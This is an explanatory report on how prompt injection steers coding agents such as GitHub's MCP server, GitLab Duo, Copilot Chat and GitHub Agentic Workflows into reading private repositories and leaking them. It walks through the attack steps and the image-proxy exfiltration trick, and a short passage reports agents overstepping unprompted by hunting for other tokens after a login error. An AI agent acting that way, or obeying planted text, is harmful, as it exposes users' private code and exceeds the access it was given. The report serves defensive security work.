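# Coding agents steered by malicious input into reading code outside their task

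## What a coding agent can read and how outside text can redirect it

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls tools to complete a software task. Developers use agents to fix bugs, review proposed changes and sort incoming bug reports. They usually give the agent their own credentials, which often allow access to far more code than the task needs. An outsider can sometimes redirect the agent to that other code, and the agent may then copy what it finds to a place where the outsider can read it. The usual technique is prompt injection, in which the outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Adversarial steering is the broader term for using prompt injection or any other malicious input to redirect an agent from its assigned task.

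### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other coding agents run much the same cycle. The user types a request. The harness, the software around the model, joins that request to standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the resulting text (the prompt) to the model. The model produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "read this file". The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

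An agent asked to fix failing tests might go through this loop six or more times. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. The model, not the user, chooses which files to open based on what earlier steps returned, so misleading text in one result can change every later step.

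The model cannot open a file itself. It outputs the name of a tool and some arguments, which *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls a tool proposal, and the harness performs the action with the user's privileges. The harness can therefore refuse any call the model makes. If it refuses none, the model has all of the user's access, which is broad on a developer's machine. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code, its own agent, can do anything they can do from the command line.

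### Repositories, issues and tokens

Most of the cases here happened on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. GitHub compares a repository to a project's folder, which holds all the project's files and each file's revision history. Anyone can view a public repository, but only the owner and the collaborators they name can view a private one. Companies usually keep their repositories under a shared account called an organisation.

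People discuss a project in two kinds of thread. An issue holds a bug report, a suggestion or a question, and anyone can open one on a public repository. A pull request proposes a specific change to the code, which the project's collaborators accept or reject.

Programs identify themselves to GitHub with a token, a credential with a fixed set of permissions. A coding agent may use a token directly or go through an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is an open standard for connecting AI tools to outside services. According to the Model Context Protocol site, an MCP server can run on the developer's own machine or as a remote service. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and open pull requests.

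### The needed, granted and reachable sets

It helps to keep three sets of files and repositories apart.

- The needed set is what the assigned task requires.
- The granted set is what the configured policy allows the agent to read.
- The reachable set is what the agent's credentials and machine can in fact open.

For example, a developer might have access to all 200 of her organisation's private repositories. She asks an agent to fix a bug in the billing service, whose code is in one repository, so the needed set contains only that repository. She gives the agent her classic personal access token, the older of GitHub's two kinds. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a classic token can access every repository that its owner can access in her organisations, as well as her personal ones. The reachable set therefore contains all 200. Unless someone has written a narrower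 policy, the granted set does too, and a single redirected run exposes 199 repositories unrelated to the bug.

If the organisation adds a line to the agent's instructions restricting it to the billing repository, the granted set shrinks to one, but the reachable set stays at 200 because the token still gives access to the same repositories. The restriction holds only as long as the model follows it. A technical limit can leave a similar gap if it doesn't cover every tool the agent uses. The sandbox in Codex applies to Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails.

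The developer could instead create a fine-grained token, the newer kind, and select only the billing repository. The token could then read only one private repository, plus public repositories, which anyone can read. This is the better fix, but it has limitations. A fine-grained token cannot cover several organisations at once, and an outside collaborator cannot use one to contribute to a repository. A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows exactly which repositories the work will need before it starts. The billing bug might turn out to be in a shared library in another repository, and the agent would then have to stop and ask for access. A broad token avoids that interruption, which is a large part of its appeal.

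### Why planted text works

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that outside text can redirect an agent because models follow instructions in content, whether or not those instructions came from the user. The harness combines the user's request, the contents of a file and the output of a command into one sequence of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). Nothing in that sequence reliably distinguishes instructions from material to work on.

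Model providers do try to mark the difference. In the interface that Codex uses, each item in the opening prompt has a role. The roles, from highest to lowest rank, are system, developer, user and assistant. But a role only indicates how much weight the model should give an item, and no separate component checks that the model does so. Bouras and colleagues cite studies in which attacks succeeded even though the prompts spelled out such a ranking. The success rate of attacks varies widely with the model and the harness.

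Willison coined "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules. In prompt injection against a coding agent, the user is the victim, and may only have asked the agent to look at the open issues. Bouras and colleagues use an older computer security term, "confused deputy", which means a program that is induced to use its authority by someone who has none.

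### Where outsiders can write

An agent at work on a repository takes in text from many places, and few of them admit only the user's words.

| Place | Who can write there | How the text reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account | The agent sorts new issues, or works on one that someone assigned to it |
| Comment | Anyone who can see the repository | The agent reads the thread around a task |
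| Pull request | Any contributor | The agent reviews the proposed change |
| README, the introductory file | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | The agent opens it to learn about the project |
| Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and skill files | The same people | The harness loads AGENTS.md automatically and skill files as prompt templates |
| Comments in source code | The same people, and the authors of outside packages | The agent reads the file around them |
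| Tool output | Whoever controls the program or web page behind it | The harness appends it to the prompt |

An outsider can also get text to an agent through the sources in the lower rows before a maintainer accepts anything. A pull request may edit the README or the source code, and an agent that reviews the pull request reads the edited version.

Who can attack whom depends on where the malicious text appears. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that maintainers write the README, which visitors' agents read, while strangers write issues, which the maintainers' own agents read. Attacks through issues are more dangerous because the maintainers' agents often hold tokens that can write to the repository.

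A person reading the same page may see nothing wrong, because GitHub doesn't display HTML comments. Most agents receive the raw text, which includes them. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text like this and found 43 attacks, roughly one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a maintainer's own sorting, review or build agent. In one attack from July 2026, an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to expose its GitHub token. The count leaves out planted instructions in plain view, so the true number of attacks is probably higher.

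### Reads, exfiltration and unwanted changes

Suppose planted text redirects the agent that is fixing the billing bug. If the agent opens the payroll repository, that is an out-of-scope read, which is a read outside the needed set, even though the token permits it. If the agent then pastes payroll code into a comment on a public issue, that is exfiltration, meaning that data has moved to a place where someone without permission can read it. An unwanted change, such as a deleted branch or a weakened security check, is a separate kind of damage.

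Out-of-scope reads, leaks and harmful changes can each happen without the others. The billing code is private, so an agent that publishes it leaks data without reading anything outside its task. Bouras and colleagues describe a change that involves neither an out-of-scope read nor a leak. A doctored test prints an official-looking note about a new signing key, and the agent pastes the attacker's key into an ordinary source file, which later lets the attacker forge logins. One action can also do two kinds of damage. For example, a public pull request that contains private text is both a change and a leak.

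Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can reverse an edit. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, states that "disclosure has no undo". Nobody can recall leaked source code, or replace it as they would a leaked password.

Some designs assume that an out-of-scope read is mostly harmless if the agent sends nothing out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier (a second model that allows or blocks actions) replaces human approval. The built-in tools for reading and searching files skip the classifier because they cannot modify anything. The design in the UT Austin slides likewise allows reads inside the project, on the grounds that what an agent reads may redirect it but only an outward action does damage.

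That reasoning is sound for the current project's files but weaker for the other 199 repositories, because reading a file creates copies of it. The harness adds the file to the prompt, and Codex resends the growing prompt to the model service with every request. Claude Code also saves each tool result in a plaintext file on the user's machine. The payroll code is then in places that the payroll team's access rules do not cover. It can also appear in anything the agent writes later in the session, including the pull request the developer asked for, so a check on outgoing data has to inspect legitimate work as well as suspicious uploads. Some files also contain credentials, which can let the agent read files it could not reach before.

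### Willison's three conditions

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. In May 2025, his *GitHub MCP Exploited* applied the phrase to a newly disclosed attack through GitHub's official MCP server, which provided all three.

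Removing any one condition stops the theft, and a coding agent's access to private data is the easiest to cut back. The task often requires untrusted content, since an agent that reviews a stranger's pull request must read it. A way to send data out is hard to remove completely because the agent usually delivers its work by pushing code or posting a comment, and either can carry stolen text. But the agent can complete the billing fix just as well without access to the other 199 repositories.

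Willison distrusts products that promise to detect attacks. He calls a 95% catch rate "very much a failing grade" in web security, where an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through. Anthropic's full classifier for auto mode caught 94.3% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts and missed 5.7%. Anthropic recommends the mode as a large improvement on running with no checks, but says it does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The two positions are compatible, because a filter of this quality makes theft rarer but is a poor reason to leave an agent with access to 199 repositories it doesn't need.

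The three conditions describe only theft. An unwanted change requires just untrusted content and a tool that can alter something. The conditions are also yes-or-no, so a token for one private repository and a token for 200 both meet the first condition, even though the possible losses are very different. The three sets capture that difference.

### Agents that leave their task unprompted

Agents also go outside their task when no attacker is involved. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens to try. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and lists it separately from prompt injection, honest mistakes and a model pursuing its own goals.

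*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep, using 500 harmless tasks that could each be finished without overstepping. Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the underlying model. OpenHands, whose harness asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. On paired tasks, Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers deleted the passage stating what the user had authorised. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.51% across 20 pairings of agent and model, but it builds its scenarios adaptively to draw out overstepping, so the rate in everyday work may well be lower.

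Neither figure measures how often agents read outside their task. Qu and colleagues also count deletions and overwrites, and they count an unauthorised read only if it touches a location they listed as sensitive, such as the folder that holds a user's SSH login keys. An agent that browsed the payroll repository because it was being too thorough might not be counted.

When an attacker steers a coding agent, the attacker chooses what it should look for and often where it should put the result. An agent that reads outside its task because it is overeager poses a different danger, since no attacker is there to receive what it reads, which may go no further than the session. A filter for planted instructions will not stop an overeager agent because there are none to find, but an access token with narrower permissions limits both kinds of run. The two can look identical in a log of file reads,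 so an investigator has to check what the agent read beforehand to tell them apart.

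## The GitHub MCP server case: one credential for public and private repositories

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published the attack that Willison cited as an example of his three conditions. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), they showed that a stranger could make information from a developer's private repositories public by writing one issue on the developer's public repository. They used demonstration repositories, so no outside user lost data.

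### The demonstration

The demonstration account owned a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects and sensitive information about the user. Anthropic's Claude Desktop, running the then very new Claude 4 Opus, connected to the account through GitHub's MCP server with a credential that could open all of these repositories. The attack had five steps.

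1. A stranger opened an issue on the Pacman repository. It looked like a request to add information about the project's author.
2. The owner asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent fetched the issues, which put the stranger's text into its prompt.
4. The agent read the owner's private repositories.
5. The agent opened a pull request on the Pacman repository containing what it had found.

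The pull request proposed an addition to the README. Anyone can view a pull request on a public repository, as heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, so nobody had to accept this one for the data to leak. The pull request disclosed information about the private repositories, including the name of one (Jupiter Star), the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. None of this is source code, but the server's file-reading tool can return source files just as easily.

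The task required reading only the Pacman repository, and arguably only its issues. Every read of a private repository was therefore out of scope, and the agent exfiltrated the private data through the pull request. It mistakenly treated a stranger's request as part of the owner's, and it accepted the stranger's assurance that the owner did not mind publication, when only the owner could give it.

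Milanta and Beurer-Kellner show that the attack can work, but they give no success rate. They also write that many off-the-shelf detectors miss it, but they don't name the detectors or give figures.

### Why the researchers called the problem architectural

Unlike earlier attacks on MCP, which had relied on a malicious tool, this one used only legitimate tools that worked correctly. The owner's credential permitted the agent to read a public issue, read a private file and open a pull request, so GitHub could check each call and correctly allow it. The harm came from the sequence, in which the agent followed a stranger's instructions in the issue and copied private data into a public pull request.

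Milanta and Beurer-Kellner describe the problem as architectural, not as a flaw in the server's code. They say it affects any agent that uses the server, whichever model the agent runs on. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also describes everything in the attack as working as designed.

The researchers claim that GitHub alone cannot resolve the problem by changing the server. This is true in that there is no bug to patch, but a server can withhold strangers' text from the agent or refuse certain calls, and GitHub has since added settings that do some of this. Invariant also had a commercial interest in saying the fix lay elsewhere, since it was promoting its own products for monitoring and restricting agents.

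### How well the confused deputy fits

The term "confused deputy", for a program induced to misuse its authority, comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

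The GitHub case resembles Hardy's in that the stranger could not open the private repositories but the agent could, and access depended only on the agent's credential. But Hardy's attacker was the compiler's own user, whereas the stranger never used the agent and instead exploited the authority of the agent's user, who was the victim. The compiler also held two authorities, one from its user and one from the system, and could not keep them apart, while the agent held a single credential for both public and private repositories.

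A bigger difference is that the stranger's issue changed what the agent was trying to do, while the compiler was still doing its usual task of writing debugging output to the file it was given.

As a remedy, Hardy recommends capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the request to look at the Pacman issues would have come with access to the Pacman repository only. The stranger could still have mentioned a private repository, but the agent could not have opened it. Capabilities would not stop an agent from following a stranger's instructions, though. If a task needed one public and one private repository, the agent would hold capabilities for both and could still copy text between them.

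Hardy also explains why Tymshare could not simply have the compiler refuse certain file names. The billing file was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. A list of repositories that an agent must not read would likewise need an update for each new sensitive repository.

### What narrower access would have left readable

The closest practical equivalent to a capability on GitHub is a token that covers only the repositories a task needs. The table shows how the available limits would apply to the demonstration.

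| Limit | Private repositories the agent could still have read |
|---|---|
| Classic token with the "repo" scope | All of them |
| Fine-grained token for all the account's repositories | All of them |
| Fine-grained token for the Pacman repository | None |
| Installation token with its default reach | All those included in the app's installation |
| Installation token for the Pacman repository | None |
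| One repository per session | None, if the rule covers every tool |

A classic token's scopes are broad categories of permission. They limit what the token can do but not which repositories it covers. When GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens in October 2022, it gave the "repo" scope as its example of this problem.

The owner of a fine-grained token can choose which repositories it covers and set each of more than 50 permissions to no access, read, or read and write. A token that could only read issues in the Pacman repository would have been enough for the owner's request. The agent might still have followed the stranger's text, but its attempts to read private files and open a pull request would have failed. An owner who selects every repository, however, gets the same exposure as before.

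In the MCP server's README, GitHub (2026) advises users to keep separate tokens for different projects. Managing these narrow tokens takes work, and GitHub allows each user only 50 fine-grained tokens, so the developer with 200 repositories could not create one for each.

Installation tokens avoid that limit. They belong to a GitHub App, an integration that an owner installs on an account and that does not depend on one person's credentials. According to GitHub's instructions for generating them, a program requesting a token can list up to 500 repositories for it to cover. If the program lists none, the token covers every repository in the installation. The token expires after an hour, which limits the use of a stolen token but would not have helped here, since the attack needed only one short session. More usefully, software can request a new, narrow token for each task without asking the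 developer to create one by hand.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner argue that token permissions are often too rigid for agents, and propose limiting agents to one repository per session. Their example policy, written for Invariant's Guardrails product, blocks any call that names a different repository from earlier calls. The agent in the demonstration started with the Pacman repository, so the policy would have blocked its first attempt to read a private one.

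Unlike a narrow token, the rule doesn't require anyone to choose the repository in advance, but within a session it is just as rigid. It would stop an agent fixing the billing bug from opening the shared library that caused it. The token can still reach the same repositories, so the rule protects only calls that pass through the component that enforces it, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. That component also needs a policy for search tools, which may take a query instead of a repository name and could return the names of private repositories.

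### Approval prompts and habitual approval

By default, Claude Desktop requires the user to confirm each tool call, so a careful owner had several chances to stop the attack. The first prompt, to fetch the public issues, would have been harmless and matched the request. The next prompts would have been for reading private repositories, which the owner had not mentioned, and the last for opening a pull request, when the owner had only asked the agent to look at issues.

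The owner could have prevented both the out-of-scope read and the leak by refusing the call to read a private repository. Refusing only the pull request would have prevented publication, but the private text would already have been in the prompt. Either way, the owner would have needed to check the details of the call. The same tool reads files in the Pacman repository and in private repositories, so only the repository name in the call distinguishes the two kinds of read.

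Milanta and Beurer-Kellner write that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions. They offer no survey or usage data, and DevClass reports the claim as their suspicion. It is still plausible, because an agent can make dozens of calls in one task, nearly all of them harmless, and a user who has approved a file-reading tool many times has little reason to expect the next call to be different. Once the user selects "Always Allow" for that tool, they no longer see the prompt that would have revealed the first read of a private repository.

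The Model Context Protocol specification calls for a human to approve tool calls, but DevClass notes that approval protects users only if they check every detail. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* argues that routine approval scales poorly and makes users less vigilant. It proposes interrupting the user only when an action matters, for example when it would reveal information to someone who could not previously see it. In the demonstration, this approach would have prompted the owner only once, at the pull request, and given them a clear reason to refuse.

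### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub's first relevant change came on 13 August 2025, when its hosted MCP server began scanning the inputs to tool calls involving public repositories and blocking any that contained a detectable secret, such as a password or token. GitHub (2025) warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would not have blocked the salary, the travel plans or the repository names in the demonstration. Users can also bypass a block in some circumstances.

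The hosted server became generally available on 4 September 2025, and GitHub added a login method with short-lived credentials that renew automatically. This reduces the damage from a stolen credential but does not change which repositories it can access. On 28 January 2026, GitHub began hiding tools that a classic token lacks the scopes to use, which also does not change which repositories the token can access. On 5 May 2026, GitHub made secret-scanning tools generally available, which let an agent check code for credentials before committing it.

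GitHub's changes of 10 December 2025 addressed the cause more directly. By default, GitHub began removing invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. This helps against text that human readers cannot see, but the issue in the demonstration was visible.

The same release introduced lockdown mode, which hides text in public repositories from the agent if its author lacks push access (permission to change the repository's code directly). The server returns an error if the agent tries to read an outsider's issue or pull request, and it leaves outsiders' comments out of other threads. Lockdown mode does not affect private repositories. A user had proposed a similar filter soon after the attack became public, and DevClass called that proposal "interesting but crude" because it would also remove useful contributions.

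Lockdown mode, which is meant to keep issues like the one in the demonstration away from the agent, was still optional in version 1.4.0 of the server, published on 17 June 2026. The documentation for that version names the tools that apply lockdown mode's filter, and the tool that lists a repository's issues is not among them. The agent in the demonstration found the planted text while going through the issue list, so an owner who relies on lockdown mode should check that it also filters that list.

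The filter also conflicts with the owner's request, because an agent in lockdown mode cannot read outsiders' bug reports. GitHub suggests turning lockdown mode off for workflows that sort issues or detect spam if they have other safety controls, but these workflows are among the most exposed to this attack.

Lockdown mode can also block too much. In Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a developer tried it on a repository where he was not a collaborator. The server blocked an outsider's issue, as intended, but also blocked one from an author he believed had push access. The error message indicated that his token lacked permission to look up the author's access. He tested only two issues, but the result suggests that the mode suits people who maintain a repository better than those who only read it.

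GitHub's *ifc* (2026), a software package in the server release of 18 May 2026, keeps strangers' text available and tracks where it goes. It defines an integrity label, which records how far a tool result's source is trusted, and a secrecy label, which records whether the data is public or private. GitHub treats all issue text as untrusted, even in private repositories. In the demonstration, the agent would have held text labeled untrusted from the issue and text labeled private from the other repositories. A policy could then have blocked the public pull request, but the agent would already have read the private data.

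The server only attaches the labels, and separate software has to enforce them. This supports the researchers' view that fully fixing the problem requires changes outside the server. Microsoft and GitHub have built experimental enforcement into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. Users must switch it on, and it does not yet cover every tool.

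## GitLab Duo and Copilot Chat: assistants that read with the viewer's permissions

The Pacman attack worked on an owner who had connected an agent to GitHub with a broad token. Two other attacks from 2025 required no setup by the victim. Legit Security, a software security company, showed that outsiders could steer GitLab Duo and GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistants built into the two code-hosting websites. Each assistant could read whatever its current user could read. Legit Security tested the attacks on its own material and reported no thefts from real users.

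GitLab is a competitor of GitHub. It calls a repository a project and a pull request a merge request.

### GitLab Duo

Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, began with a test of where planted instructions would work. The researchers hid them in merge request descriptions, issue descriptions, comments on both, source code and commit messages (developers' notes on their changes). Duo, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, followed the instructions in all of these places. It answered questions using the whole context of a page, including text that the viewer could not see.

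Duo also had the same access as the person asking, including to private projects. Users could ask it about a merge request they did not have open, which is useful for comparing two changes. This also meant that text on one page could direct Duo to a different project.

In the main demonstration, the researchers hid instructions in the source code of a merge request on a public project. When the victim asked Duo an ordinary question about the file, Duo fetched code changes from a private iOS project the victim was working on and included them, encoded, in its answer. Legit Security writes that the same technique could retrieve confidential issues, such as a report of an unfixed vulnerability.

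The private code leaked through the victim's browser. A web page can include an image from another server, which the browser requests when it displays the page, and the image's address can contain data. Duo's answer included an image whose address contained the private code, so the browser sent the code to the researchers' server when it displayed the answer, without the victim clicking anything. GitLab filtered Duo's answers for dangerous HTML, but by default the filter allowed image tags.

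### CamoLeak

Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found the Copilot Chat vulnerability in June 2025. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates its severity 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The company gave no score for the GitLab flaw. Press coverage of the Copilot Chat vulnerability began on 8 October 2025, according to OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025).

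Mayraz hid his instructions in a pull request description, using GitHub's official feature for invisible comments. The repository's owner received the usual notification, which did not show the hidden text. When Mayraz visited the page from a second account, that account's Copilot also received the instructions.

Copilot used the permissions of whoever asked the question. In Mayraz's tests, it read a private organisation's private repository and an issue in a private project that described an unfixed vulnerability. It also searched the victim's entire codebase for a key to Amazon's cloud service.

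Extracting the private text was harder than on GitLab. In an early version of the attack, Copilot displayed a link with the text in its address, and the victim had to click it. An image would have loaded without a click, but GitHub's content security policy, which lists the servers a browser may load content from, blocked images from outside GitHub. GitHub does show outside images in README files, but it fetches them through its own proxy, Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. Mayraz found a way to convey private text through images with validly signed addresses. The victim's browser contacted only GitHub, as the policy required, and Camo then contacted Mayraz's server.

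The policy failed because a permitted server forwarded requests to servers that were not permitted. Network limits on the machine running the assistant would not have helped either, because the victim's browser sent the requests.

### Whose access the attacker borrows

In both attacks, the attacker could not open the private code but the victim could, and the assistant read it with the victim's permissions. This is the confused deputy problem again, because the website checked only whether the victim was allowed to open the private project, not whether she had asked to.

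How much an attacker can steal therefore depends on who asks the question. A senior engineer at a large company might expose hundreds of private projects, while a newcomer who has none would expose none. One hidden comment can affect every user who consults the assistant on that page, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance who will visit. But the planted text has to point to a particular project or, as in the search for the cloud key, describe something worth finding.

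Suppose a reviewer can open five of her company's private projects, including payroll. She also helps maintain a public library on GitLab. A stranger opens a merge request on the library, and she asks Duo to summarise it. The needed set contains that merge request and perhaps related library files. The reachable set contains the library, all five private projects and anything else public. The granted set is the same, because Duo's policy allowed whatever she could open.

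Before GitLab's fix, the attack would have run as follows.

1. The stranger hides instructions in the merge request's description.
2. The reviewer asks for a summary, and Duo reads the description, hidden text included.
3. Duo opens a merge request in the payroll project. GitLab allows this because the reviewer has access.
4. Duo answers with a summary and an image whose address contains payroll code.
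5. The reviewer's browser requests the image, and the stranger's server receives the code.

The out-of-scope read happens at step 3 and the exfiltration at step 5. The summary could be accurate, so the reviewer might have no reason to suspect anything. Duo also read the project under her account, so a log that recorded only the account would show her opening a project she works on every week.

### What the fixes closed

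Legit Security reported the Duo flaw to GitLab on 12 February 2025. GitLab's public code history shows the fix in a release dated 7 April, 54 days later. The new code sanitises links in Duo's answers unless they lead to GitLab's documentation, to gitlab.com or to the customer's own GitLab site. According to Legit Security, Duo no longer displays images or forms that point to outside domains, and the published attack no longer works.

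Accounts differ on whether GitLab also fixed the prompt injection. Legit Security writes that GitLab acknowledged it as a security issue and confirmed that it had fixed both problems. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reports that GitLab fixed the display flaw but declined to treat the remaining prompt injection risks as a security issue, because they did not directly lead to unauthorised access or code execution. The fix documented in the code history changes how Duo's answers appear but not Duo's access to private projects, though GitLab may have changed something else on its servers.

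GitHub fixed CamoLeak by 14 August 2025. Legit Security writes that GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat completely. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, GitHub described the fix more narrowly to Mayraz, saying it prevented the use of Camo to leak sensitive user information. Both descriptions concern how data could leave Copilot Chat, and neither mentions a change to what Copilot may read.

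In June 2024, Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* described GitHub's earlier fix for a similar leak, which blocked images from untrusted domains in the VS Code editor's version of Copilot Chat. Willison also listed earlier cases of the same flaw in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and other products. CamoLeak showed that a rule based on domains can fail when a trusted domain relays requests, so removing images altogether is the stronger fix. GitLab's fix still relies on a list of trusted domains, but it covers links. What happened to the links in Mayraz's early version is unclear from the published accounts of GitHub's fix. Links are a weaker route because the user has to click them, but the assistant can present them under any label.

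### Whether the assistant can still make the read

In the reviewer's case, GitLab's fix stops step 5. The browser no longer requests the image, so the stranger receives nothing. Steps 1 to 3 can still happen, and payroll code can still appear in a conversation about a public library.

GitLab's reported position is partly persuasive, because the reviewer is entitled to see payroll code and showing it to her discloses nothing. Closing the image route might be enough if the code could appear only in the answer on her screen, but assistants also write comments and reviews that other people can read.

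rogerace's *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (2025), a bug report filed on 1 June, almost two months after the fix, describes a test of such a route. The security researcher set up a public project with a merge request whose discussion linked to a confidential issue. Outsiders could see the link but not the issue's title. He then used a second account, as an outsider, to post a comment that looked like a short greeting but contained hidden instructions. When the project's owner asked Duo to review the merge request, Duo looked up the title and published it in the review, where the outsider could read it.

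The researcher also ran reviews without the planted comment. In these, Duo sometimes mentioned the link but never fetched the title, so the comment caused the read. The leak was small, and he rated its effect on confidentiality as low. It still shows that, after the display fix, an outsider could steer Duo into reading something only the victim could open and receive the result without any image. In November 2025, *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* (Underhill, 2025) reported that GitLab had patched a prompt injection flaw in Duo, which may have been this one.

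The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes a different route, since patched, by which hidden text in a GitHub issue could make Copilot leak an access token from GitHub's online development environment.

GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* describes other protections that GitLab has added to its newer Duo Agent Platform. Chat on the website still has the same access as the user. The table shows how these protections and the earlier display fix apply to the reviewer's five private projects.

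| Protection | Private projects the assistant can still read |
|---|---|
| Display fix of April 2025 | All five |
| User approval for calls that write to GitLab | All five |
| Injection detection that only logs, the default on GitLab.com | All five |
| Injection detection that blocks | All five, if it misses the attack |
| Denylists | Everything not on a list |
| Limiting an automated job to one top-level group | Those in the same group |

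GitLab writes that, without strict limits on tools, security for chat on its website "relies primarily on human approval". The user approves writes but not reads. The reviewer could therefore stop Duo from posting payroll code in a comment, but approval would not have stopped the original attack, in which the browser loaded an image and Duo wrote nothing to GitLab.

GitLab also tries to make the model less likely to follow planted text by using tags in its prompts to separate code and other material from instructions. GitLab warns in its documentation that these guardrails "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities". The tags also don't restrict what the assistant can read, which still includes all five private projects.

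Only the last two rows of the table reduce what the assistant can open. A top-level group is roughly GitLab's equivalent of a GitHub organisation, and the group limit applies to the automated jobs that GitLab calls flows, not to chat. If the library belongs to a different top-level group from the company's five projects, a flow limited to the library's group cannot read any of those projects. If the company keeps everything in one group, the flow can read any of the five that the reviewer has permission to read.

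GitLab also suggests splitting a code review between two agents. One reads the merge request and prepares notes, and the other, which has no tools for reading, posts a review based on those notes. This keeps the stranger's original text away from the agent that can post, but private code may still reach that agent. If the reading agent can open the payroll project, planted text could lead it to include payroll code in its notes, and the posting agent could not reliably recognise that code as private. The split is much safer when the reading agent can open only the project under review.

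Limiting chat in the same way would stop reviewers from asking about changes in other projects, which they sometimes need to do. A compromise would be to let the assistant open another project only when the user names it in her own message. The reviewer asked about one merge request on the library, so Duo's attempt to open payroll would fail however persuasive the hidden text was. The website would have to enforce this rule outside the model, based only on what the user typed.

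## GitLost: a public issue answered with private repository contents

A rule based on what the user typed works only if there is a user. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which has been in preview since February 2026, can start an agent without one whenever something happens in a repository. Apart from the workflow's standing instructions, the agent's only request may be an issue written by a stranger. On 6 July 2026, Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, published a demonstration in which one of these agents answered a public issue with a file from a private repository. Noma called the attack GitLost.

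### How a written instruction becomes an automated job

GitHub Actions runs jobs in response to events, such as a new issue or a change to the code. Developers normally spell out each step of a job in a configuration file. With Agentic Workflows, a developer describes the job in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into an Actions job that runs an agent. The agent can be GitHub Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini, according to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, which reproduces settings from Noma's test.

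A short block of settings at the top of her file specifies the event that starts the job, the job's permissions, the agent, and the kinds of output the agent may produce. The agent proposes a comment or a pull request, and a separate job with write permission posts it. The agent reads from GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, as in the Pacman attack, but here the server runs behind a gateway that keeps the credentials away from the agent.

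### The demonstration

*GitLost*, by Sasi Levi, describes a workflow that responded to issues when someone assigned them. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma used two of its own repositories, one public and one private, rather than those of a real organisation.

1. The researchers opened an issue on the public repository. It looked like a follow-up from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting, and its questions included one about a file in the private repository.
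2. The assignment of the issue started the workflow.
3. The agent read the issue and set about answering its questions.
4. The agent fetched the README from the public repository and the README from the private one.
5. The agent proposed a reply containing both, and the posting job published it as a comment on the public issue.

The private README contained only a title and a few words, so the leak itself was trivial, but the agent's tools could have returned source files in the same way. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the same run also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

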